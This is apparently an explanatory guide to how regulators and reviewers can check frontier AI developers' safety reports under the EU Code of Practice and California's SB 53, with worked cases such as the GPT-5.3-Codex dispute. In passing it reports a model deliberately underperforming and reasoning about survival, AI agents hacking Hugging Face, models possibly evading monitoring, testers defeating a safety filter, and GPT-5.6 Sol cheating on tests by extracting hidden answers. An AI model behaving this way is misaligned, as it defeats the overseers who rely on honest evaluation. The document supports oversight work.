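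The company may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case elicitation was weak or people get around the safeguards. But the company chooses both the levels and the margin, so a lenient framework could meet the formal requirements. To object, the AI Office would have to argue that the levels were not "appropriate", the term the chapter uses.

At least once a year, the company must check whether its framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, noting every lapse and the reasons. This record would be more useful than the framework to a reviewer looking for broken promises. The Code requires companies to send the AI Office only the framework and its updates without being asked, so the Office should request the yearly assessment.

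### The Model Report

The Model Report is the main document a reviewer will receive. The company must give the AI Office access to it by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late. Those three weeks are almost as long as the public waited for Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the meantime, the Office gets an interim report with the company's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, which may not include the test results behind them.

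The full report describes every version of the model that the company sells or uses, and how their safeguards differ. It explains why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margin is, and what foreseeable conditions would make the explanation invalid. A reviewer should keep that list of conditions, since the company has to update the report when one of them occurs.

The company must supply all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. It must describe how it ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how much access and time its own testers and any outside testers had. Under SB 53, an official can ask for most of this but cannot treat its absence as a breach. The chapter does not specifically mention the number of attempts per task, but a company could hardly describe how it ran a test without giving that number. The company decides which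 results are relevant, which leaves some room for selective reporting.

The report must also contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If software crashes spoiled one run in ten, a random sample of five would include a spoiled run only 41 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^5), while a sample of fifty would include one 99.5 per cent of the time. The Office could also pick the run numbers itself instead of relying on the company's random selection.

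Signatories must update the report when something materially undermines their reasons for judging the risks acceptable. If a deliberate change to the model would do this, they must finish the update before releasing the change. They must also send a new version every six months for their most capable models, except for models that have not changed or that a stronger one will replace within a month.

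The public may get much less than the AI Office, because a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive material. California's officials receive less evidence than the AI Office does, but the state requires a public transparency report for every new frontier model.

| Document | Who owes it | AI Office | Public |
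|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All providers, except for open-source models without systemic risk | On request | No duty to publish |
| Summary of training content | All providers | Can read the public version | Yes |
| Serious-incident reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Unprompted | No duty to publish |
| Safety framework | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Unprompted, within five business days of approval | Summary, if necessary |
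| Model Report | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Unprompted, by release, or up to 15 business days later | Summary, if necessary |
| Detailed records of evaluations and safeguards | Signatories with systemic-risk models | On request, for at least ten years after release | No duty to publish |

### When outsiders must test the model

Appendix 3.5 of the chapter requires the company to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and they need relevant expertise and adequate information security. The company must give them enough time and suitable access, which can include access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the chapter, 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's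 Astra, but whether OpenAI fell short of the Code also depends on what its other evaluators received.

A company can skip external evaluation in two cases. It can do so for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any.

The reference model must either have gone on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment, with a Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The company must know the reference model well, as it does its own models, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must also meet three conditions. The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of the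 dangerous ability in question, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company also knows of no other difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

Suppose a signatory released a model called Alder in November 2025 after a full assessment that included outside testers. A year later, the company wants to release Birch, a cheaper model that can work unattended for several hours. Alder can serve as the reference because the company built it, delivered a Model Report on it, and has found no new reason to worry about it.

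The company starts with biological weapons. Birch has the same filters as Alder and scores slightly lower on a large test of general ability. On a biology test of 200 questions, Birch scores 47 per cent and Alder 50, so the exemption seems to apply. But with so few questions, the standard error of the gap is about 5 percentage points, if the scores are independent. Birch's true score could therefore be some 7 points higher than Alder's. The chapter requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error, so the reviewer should ask for a bigger test. With 5,000 questions, the standard error would fall to about 1 point, and a 3-point gap would be fairly convincing. The reviewer should also ask whether Birch could use its ability to work unattended for hours to plan experiments that Alder could not.

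Hacking is easier to decide. Birch scores 62 per cent on the hacking test, compared with 55 for Alder, and an attacker could leave Birch working on a target overnight. Either fact would probably rule out the exemption, so the company needs external evaluators for hacking even if it can do without them for biology. If Birch had scored clearly higher on general ability, the exemption would not have applied to any of the four risks.

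The company now has to find evaluators. The chapter's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days. With another 20 for testing, the company should start at least eight weeks before release. If it opened the call four weeks before release and then reported that nobody was available, a reviewer could reasonably reply that it had not searched early. If it starts in time and no qualified group applies, it can rely on its own tests, but it must treat the missing outside evidence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Model Report has to explain why the exemption applies. If Birch's safety margin is the same as it would have been with outside testing, the company has probably ignored the extra uncertainty.

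The company decides for itself whether each exemption applies, and the AI Office may not see its reasoning until release. The similarly-safe test might also let risk rise gradually. If each new model can score two points higher than the last and then become the next reference, the fifth could be ten points above the model that outsiders tested. The Office could object that a model that skipped external evaluation has not completed the full assessment and so cannot be a reference, but the text does not settle this.

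After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules for responsible testing, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. An official can compare these findings with the Model Report.

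### What signing the Code changes

Providers may rely on the Code to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Providers that follow such a standard would have a legal presumption of conformity. The articles do not give that presumption to providers that follow the Code, so a company that signs has a recognised way to show compliance but could still be found in breach.

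The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In July 2025 Meta said it would not sign, and xAI said it would sign only the Safety and Security chapter.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties but must show the Commission that it meets them by adequate alternative means. Reviewing such a company is harder because it doesn't have to submit a Model Report, so the AI Office may have to request the evidence piece by piece and judge it against the general wording of the Act. The Office can still use the Code as a checklist for what to request. If the company has no random samples or outside tests, the Office cannot call that a breach of the Code, but it can ask what the company did instead.

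### From a request for information to a recall

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Before any formal step, the AI Office may hold what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the provider to try to settle questions informally.

A formal inquiry usually begins with a request for information. Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the possible fines. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for what they supply. If the Commission needed a developer's test logs to assess compliance, it could request them under this power, whereas SB 53 does not let California demand them.

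Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model directly, after consulting the European AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Office can do this when the information it requested is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. The Act requires the Commission to set out the detailed arrangements for these evaluations in separate rules.

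Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to comply with its documentation and copyright duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". If the provider offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

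The European Commission set up a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office. The panel can alert the Office to a systemic risk, which may lead to an evaluation, and its members can also carry out evaluations. This gives the Office a source of information about risks other than the developer's reports. The panel can ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work, but it depends on the Commission to obtain confidential evidence.

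### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

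Some requests concerned safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release. Some providers received no request because the Office had already been in close contact with them. A separate set of questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal inquiries.

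Although the requests were titled "Simple request for information", the companies had a duty to answer them. They probably faced no immediate penalty for failing to. Under Article 91, the provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply" the information, and Mondaq describes these requests as legally binding. Euractiv reports that the Commission follows an unanswered request with another, and only then can it fine the company for silence. For AI systems that the Office supervises directly, Mondaq explains that a company need not answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer.

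The Commission did not initially name the recipients. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were two of them, and krone.at's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit* added Google. The Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI incidents. The documents concerned incidents in which the companies' models had hacked outside organisations during tests. Virkkunen's description of these requests closely matches the August requests, so the October reports probably identified earlier recipients rather than a new round.

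According to Mätzler, by December the Office had also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and had appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

These incidents also exposed a dispute about how early in a model's development the Act applies. Legal experts question whether the Act covers the incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) and Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replies that the Commission can act from the testing phase onward if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules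 will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

The Act supports both sides. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, but Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. The Commission's case is stronger when the tested model is a version of one already on sale than when it is a research model that no customer has used. A developer could contest a request about such a research model.

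### How far the AI Office can verify what it receives

The argument that the EU system is verifiable rests on the Commission's power to look beyond the developer's report. The Commission can request logs, run tests, bring in its own experts and, in extreme cases, have a model withdrawn. Regnier calls the rules "fully fit for purpose" and says they have already forced providers to hand over information. He declined to give details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office has checked any of that information.

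However, the developer writes the Model Report, chooses most of the tests, selects the external evaluators and decides whether an exemption applies. If a report contains plausible errors, the Office may not suspect them. A request for information does not solve this problem on its own, because the reply also comes from the developer, and a company that tested weakly can answer every question truthfully.

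The first evidence in a case need not come from the developer. It could be an alert from the scientific panel, a complaint from a company that uses the model, a whistleblower's message or an outside evaluator's published finding. The Code also lets external evaluators send details of their access and resources directly to the AI Office. These sources are more likely to expose a problem that someone outside the developer's management has noticed than one that nobody has looked for.

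The Office could look for such problems by testing models itself, without waiting for a bad answer. Article 92 allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks "in particular" after an alert from the panel, which implies that the Office can also start one without an alert. Testing even a few models a year would give it results that no developer had produced or selected, provided it could get the models promptly. After US export control orders, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an unnamed EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to the AFP report in The New Indian Express.

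## Checking a report for omissions and broken commitments

A reviewer without access to the model can still do a *desk review*, which means checking the report against other documents: first the legal list of contents, then the developer's own safety framework, then earlier reports from the developer and its rivals. This can reveal missing items, contradictions and broken promises, but it cannot show that a plausible test result is true.

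The best-known attempt so far concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. A watchdog group used public documents to accuse OpenAI of breaking the new law.

### Comparing the report with the law

The reviewer can start with a table that lists each item the law requires and where the report covers it. A missing item can lead to a fine. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to publish a required document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Only the state can sue for this penalty.

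Most of the rows for GPT-5.3-Codex are easy to fill. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the model's ability to speed up AI research. It also names the outside testers: Apollo Research, the security company Irregular, the UK's AI Security Institute, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The card has no list of supported languages and no contact address, both of which SB 53 requires, so a reviewer should look for them elsewhere on OpenAI's website before recording an omission.

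The risks the card leaves out matter more. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes radiological and nuclear weapons, but the card has no results for either. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), explains why. OpenAI measures its "tracked categories" for each major release, while nuclear and radiological risk is a "research category" that it is still studying. SB 53 does not prescribe particular tests, so the gap is probably not a breach. The reviewer can still ask whether OpenAI assessed these risks at all.

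The framework's threshold for harm is also much higher than SB 53's. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while SB 53's threshold is more than 50 people or $1 billion. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage could therefore be catastrophic under SB 53 but not severe under the framework. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms, so the reviewer should ask which assessment covered harms between the two thresholds.

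### Comparing the report with the developer's framework

Next, the reviewer needs the version of the framework that was in force on the release date. Most of its useful promises have the form "if a model reaches this level, we will do that". For each one, the reviewer looks in the report for evidence that the model reached the level and that the company kept the promise.

OpenAI's framework rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in real operations. The framework requires security controls for such a model, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against *misalignment* before large-scale internal use. Misalignment here means the model acting against its developer's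 intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

OpenAI's statements about the rating differ slightly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but was treating it as High because it could not rule this out. OpenAI also wrote that this precaution activated the safeguards, so they should apply under either statement.

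The card describes the safeguards against misuse at length, including filters, account monitoring and attempts by outsiders to defeat them, but its passage on misalignment is much shorter. OpenAI was monitoring employees' use of the model only after the fact, and wrote that this would not prevent harm well enough for a formal report on internal safeguards. If the framework required those safeguards, the card gives a reviewer little reason to think they were in place.

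The Midas Project, the watchdog group, made this case within days of the release. It argued that OpenAI had violated its framework and therefore SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the misalignment safeguards were required only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy.

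### Whether the wording was ambiguous

In the framework's table entry for High cyber ability, the phrase "in conjunction with" and the condition about long-range autonomy appear in the column that describes the risk. The column that lists the required safeguards unconditionally requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

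OpenAI's reading has some support. According to the risk column, a model that is good at hacking would need misalignment safeguards because, if it could also act alone for long periods, it might get past the company's own monitoring. The entry for biological and chemical weapons doesn't require these safeguards, which suggests that OpenAI wrote them for the specific danger of a model evading monitoring. The condition about acting alone could therefore reasonably apply to the safeguards too. Still, the unconditional reading is more natural, and OpenAI acknowledged in the card that its wording could give that impression.

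OpenAI's evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy is the weaker part of its defence. The company wrote that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a public set of tasks done through a computer's command line. OpenAI treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule that out, but it did not apply the same standard to long-range autonomy, which it treated as absent because it had no evidence of it. If it had applied that standard to both abilities, the model would probably have needed the misalignment safeguards even on the company's own reading.

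Other results in the card are mixed. OpenAI wrote that simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI saw the model reach new findings after tens of hours of analysis, but the model solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Apollo found low rates of covert behaviour but reported that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about biology or chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about "optimizing for survival". OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence yet that the model tended to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control. Apollo's findings don't contradict that statement, but a reviewer should ask how OpenAI weighed them.

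The public documents do not show how widely OpenAI used the model internally, so a reviewer cannot tell whether the use was "large-scale". They also do not show when OpenAI settled on its reading, though the company wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. Dated minutes of its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends safeguards, could show whether staff had applied the condition before the release or found it afterwards. Testers would need to check whether the model lacked long-range autonomy.

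SB 53's good-faith exception may not help OpenAI, because it covers statements and the main allegation is that the company failed to follow its framework. OpenAI also promised to make its meaning explicit in future versions of the framework. If the clarifying note in the card already amounted to a material change, OpenAI had to publish the new version within SB 53's 30-day limit.

No authority is known to have ruled on the allegation. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. California later began investigating OpenAI over a separate July 2026 incident in which the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a subpoena for information about that and other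 cybersecurity incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, and that no court had ruled on either claim.

The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, saw the incident as support for the February complaint. He told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, that the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were. But the attack involved two newer models, so it is weak evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. It does make the missing safeguards harder to excuse for the newer models, because OpenAI's reading of the framework no longer clearly justifies leaving them out.

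### Comparing the report with earlier and rival reports

OpenAI's earlier reports strengthen the Midas Project's argument that the company should have clarified its rules before the release. In the November 2025 card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI wrote that the model was not High in cybersecurity but that it expected models to cross the threshold soon. It then had almost three months before the release to fix the wording of a rule it expected to need.

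Comparing reports can also reveal copied text. The security section of the GPT-5.3-Codex card describes protecting the "model weights used to power ChatGPT agent", an older product whose card OpenAI published in July 2025. The same protections may well apply to both, but the reviewer should ask whether anyone checked the description for the new model.

Scores from different reports are harder to compare because developers change their tests. The card includes results from Cyber Range, OpenAI's set of simulated computer networks for the model to attack. OpenAI added four scenarios for this release, for a total of fifteen. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts. The middle column below gives the published pass rates, and the last column gives the rates without the four new scenarios.

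| Model | All 15 scenarios | 11 older scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 53% | 73% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 91% |

GPT-5.3-Codex leads on both measures, but its lead over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shrinks from 20 points to 9, or one scenario. The 47 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking includes the four new scenarios as failures, although the card gives no result for them. OpenAI had also repaired an unintended flaw in one of the older scenarios, so an earlier model's pass there may not reflect the same skill. People outside the company could recalculate the rates only because the card discloses the new scenarios and the repair, and OpenAI published the result for each scenario.

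Other companies' reports help the reviewer judge what is practical. If one company names its outside testers and gives the number of attempts per task, another will find it hard to argue that doing so is impossible. But California doesn't require companies to match the industry's best practice, so comparing reports there gives the reviewer questions to ask the company but rarely reveals a breach.

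### What scoring studies found

Researchers have already made some of these comparisons. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published safety frameworks and gave a reason, supporting quotations and a suggested improvement for each of their 780 scores, so a reviewer can look up a company and find the weak points in its framework.

The frameworks fell furthest short of the best existing practice on governance, the rules about who makes decisions and who checks them. The median company scored 20 per cent on these criteria, while a company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would have scored 75 per cent. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail something like an executive responsible for risk. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without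 a measurable condition. The scoring involved judgement and measured whether a commitment was present, not its quality.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader range of disclosure. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of whether they disclose things such as their training data, computing power, safety testing, and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in the 2024 edition to 40. The researchers had changed some of the indicators and added new companies, so the fall does not by itself show that each company disclosed less. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

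IBM scored high even though, as METR noted, it had not written a framework for severe risks. A company can earn a high score by being very open about its data and computing power while saying little about biological weapons. A high score also does not show that a company's disclosures are accurate. A company that fully described a careless test could score higher than one that ran a careful test and published little about it.

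A narrower standard is more useful for checking a single set of results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed one for chemical and biological tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A reviewer can use it to check whether a report explains how a test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and graded it, and how they elicited the model's abilities. The reviewer can also check whether the report gives the model's results and a human baseline, and explains what the developer concluded and why.

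The biology section of the GPT-5.3-Codex card is fairly strong on baselines. For one test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI gave the number of questions (108), the number of scientists who took it (19), and their median score (42 per cent). OpenAI also disclosed that the model sometimes refused to answer, and that it counted refusals as successes when judging whether a model had crossed a threshold, so that refusals would not hide an ability. The section gives much less detail about elicitation, and a reader cannot tell how many prompts OpenAI tried or whether it gave the model extra training for the tests. A reviewer following STREAM would ask about this, but a complete answer would still not show whether the test measures the danger.

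### Redactions and how to ask about them

Some of the omissions may be deliberate. OpenAI described the safeguards section of the card as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report. It left out details that it considered unsuitable for publication, such as information that attackers could use. The Safety Advisory Group relied on the internal report when it found that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, so the public can see only part of the evidence for that finding.

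A summary is harder to challenge than a document with blacked-out lines, because the reader can't see where the missing passages would be. It may also escape SB 53's rules on redaction, since a company could argue that writing a shorter document for the public isn't redaction and that the rules don't cover its internal report. The reviewer should ask whether a longer version exists, even if the published one has no visible gaps.

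The card also shows how much a company can publish safely. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past the filter that blocks dangerous hacking requests, and found six methods that worked on every sample request they received. The UK's AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. OpenAI published these figures without explaining the methods, so another developer would struggle to argue that its testers' hours or success rates are too dangerous to disclose.

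A request for withheld material is more likely to succeed if it is narrow. The reviewer should quote the conclusion that depends on the material, ask what kind of information the company removed and why, and request only what is needed to check that conclusion. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the request could cover the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the test results it relied on, but not the prompts that defeated the filter. If the company is worried about leaks, the reviewer could offer to read the document at its offices or have a government testing institute read it and report back.

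A reviewer's legal power to obtain documents depends on the jurisdiction. In the EU, signatories of the Code of Practice must normally send the AI Office unredacted Model Reports. In California, complying with a request is voluntary unless the Attorney General issues a subpoena, and even then the state may not get everything. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

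If a company refuses to disclose the basis for a conclusion, the reviewer should record the conclusion as unsupported. The conclusion may still be true, since the company may be protecting a legitimate secret, but an official should not rely on it if no one outside the company has seen its basis.

### Looking for patterns in the numbers

Reviewers in other fields have also tested self-reported figures statistically. The US Toxics Release Inventory is a public database of the toxic chemicals that industrial plants report releasing each year. De Marchi and Hamilton checked these figures in two ways in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006).

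Plants reported large falls in their emissions of certain chemicals, but air monitors run by the US Environmental Protection Agency did not always record similar falls.

They also examined the first digits of the reported amounts. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9. This pattern is called Benford's law, and under it the probability of a first digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). Made-up numbers tend not to follow it. The monitor readings followed the pattern, but the plants' figures for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not.

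Neither result proves that a particular plant lied. A plant that estimates its emissions and rounds the result can distort the digits without meaning to deceive, and a monitor also picks up pollution from other sources. But an inspector can use the results to decide which chemicals to examine first, and can apply the method without access to the plants.

AI reports do not yet contain enough suitable numbers for the digit test. The test works best on hundreds of figures that vary enormously in size, and a system card has far fewer. Most of them are percentages, which cannot exceed 100 and often cluster together. If a strong model scores between 80 and 95 per cent on every test, all its scores will begin with 8 or 9, which breaks Benford's law even if the developer reports them honestly.

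The comparison with monitors is closer to possible, since government institutes and private evaluators also test models. But they rarely run the same test on the same version in the same way. Even in its own work on GPT-5.3-Codex, Irregular ran at least one of the older models with different software. A gap between two scores could come from a misleading report, but also from differences in the software, the model version or the number of attempts.

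Regulators could collect better data if they required every developer to report a few counts regularly, using the same definitions. They could start with the hours that outsiders spent attacking a safeguard and the number of times they broke it, since OpenAI has already published both. Developers could include these counts in the summaries of internal risk they send to California, but SB 53 does not prescribe any figures.

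## Checking whether the reported results support the safety claim

A developer can publish every required document, report every figure correctly and still draw a conclusion that its tests do not support. Developers usually claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability based on its failed attempts at a task in testing. Saying that the model cannot do the task is a stronger claim than saying that it failed in those tests, because it also covers people who will use better prompts, other tools or many more attempts.

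A model may fail a test because the software crashed, because the testers gave up too soon, or because it did badly on purpose, as GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did in Apollo Research's tests. A reviewer should therefore ask which version the developer tested, how hard the testers tried to get the model to show the ability, how many attempts they allowed and how they scored them. The reviewer also needs to know how well people did on the same task, and who set the danger threshold and when.

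### What repeated failures can rule out

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 50 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50, which equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 5.8 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the testers have ruled out success rates above 5.8 per cent, but not a success rate of one in 20.

If a model fails all *n* attempts at a task, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). With 10 failures, the limit is about 26 per cent. A model that fails all 16 attempts at a network in OpenAI's Cyber Range could still have a true success rate of 17 per cent. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent would require 299 attempts, all failures, which is expensive if each attempt takes hours.

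A success rate of 5.8 per cent matters because an attacker can try again. At that rate, someone would have about an even chance of succeeding within 12 attempts.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that other people will use the model as the testers did. Fifty attempts with the same bad prompt mostly show that the prompt is bad. More attempts reduce statistical uncertainty but don't fix poor elicitation.

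The same arithmetic applies when a developer reports that a model never misbehaved. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Which version the developer tested

An older dispute over a maths test shows how far a tested model can differ from the released one. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research institute Epoch AI (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). Epoch AI published its test of the released model on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*), and that model scored about 10 per cent (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

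OpenAI's figure may still have been accurate for the model it tested. Epoch AI noted that the results might come from different sets of problems, an earlier set of 180 and a later set of 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early o3 on a different benchmark, said the public version was a different model and that every released setting used less computing power, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use.

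Test results may not support a safety claim if the company tested its model with little computing power and then let customers or staff use it with far more. The reviewer should compare the tested version with the strongest one in use, including any version reserved for internal use.

Reported results may come from a different model than the one released, as with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Testing a stronger version is a cautious way to check whether the released model lacks an ability. But METR also estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3, and this estimate concerned a different internal model. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds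 for autonomy. thezvi objected because the internal model and Mythos 5.2 are reasonably close in ability.

Comparisons with older models can be wrong for the same reason. OpenAI warned in the Astra card that scores for its earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. It also corrected some of Astra's scores on 22 September, 19 days after publication, because it had misconfigured a health test. A reviewer should keep dated copies of a card to see which figures have changed.

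### How hard the testers tried

Testers can unintentionally understate a model's ability by reusing prompts chosen for another model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell records of tests from records of real use. Researchers in an earlier study had chosen five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and asked every model the same five. Li and colleagues instead searched a pool of 20 questions for the best set for each model. This raised measured ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, although GPT-5.4's score barely rose.

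They also found that questions chosen for one model could do little better than chance on another, and that testers could not predict which models a fixed set would suit. A developer that tunes its prompts on one model and reuses them on the next may therefore underestimate the new model's abilities. The reviewer should ask what the testers changed for the new model, and whether they stopped tuning because scores had levelled off or because the launch date had arrived.

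According to Ryan, Anthropic has warned that results can also change with the order of the answer options, or with whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended. If the result depends on the format, the reviewer needs to see results from other formats as well as the one that gave the reassuring score.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate of the model's *time horizon* depended almost entirely on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. A time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests or using forbidden strategies, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested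 with the same software.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its judgement that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement rested partly on other scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The judgement may well be right, but a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would not know how little it depended on the time horizon.

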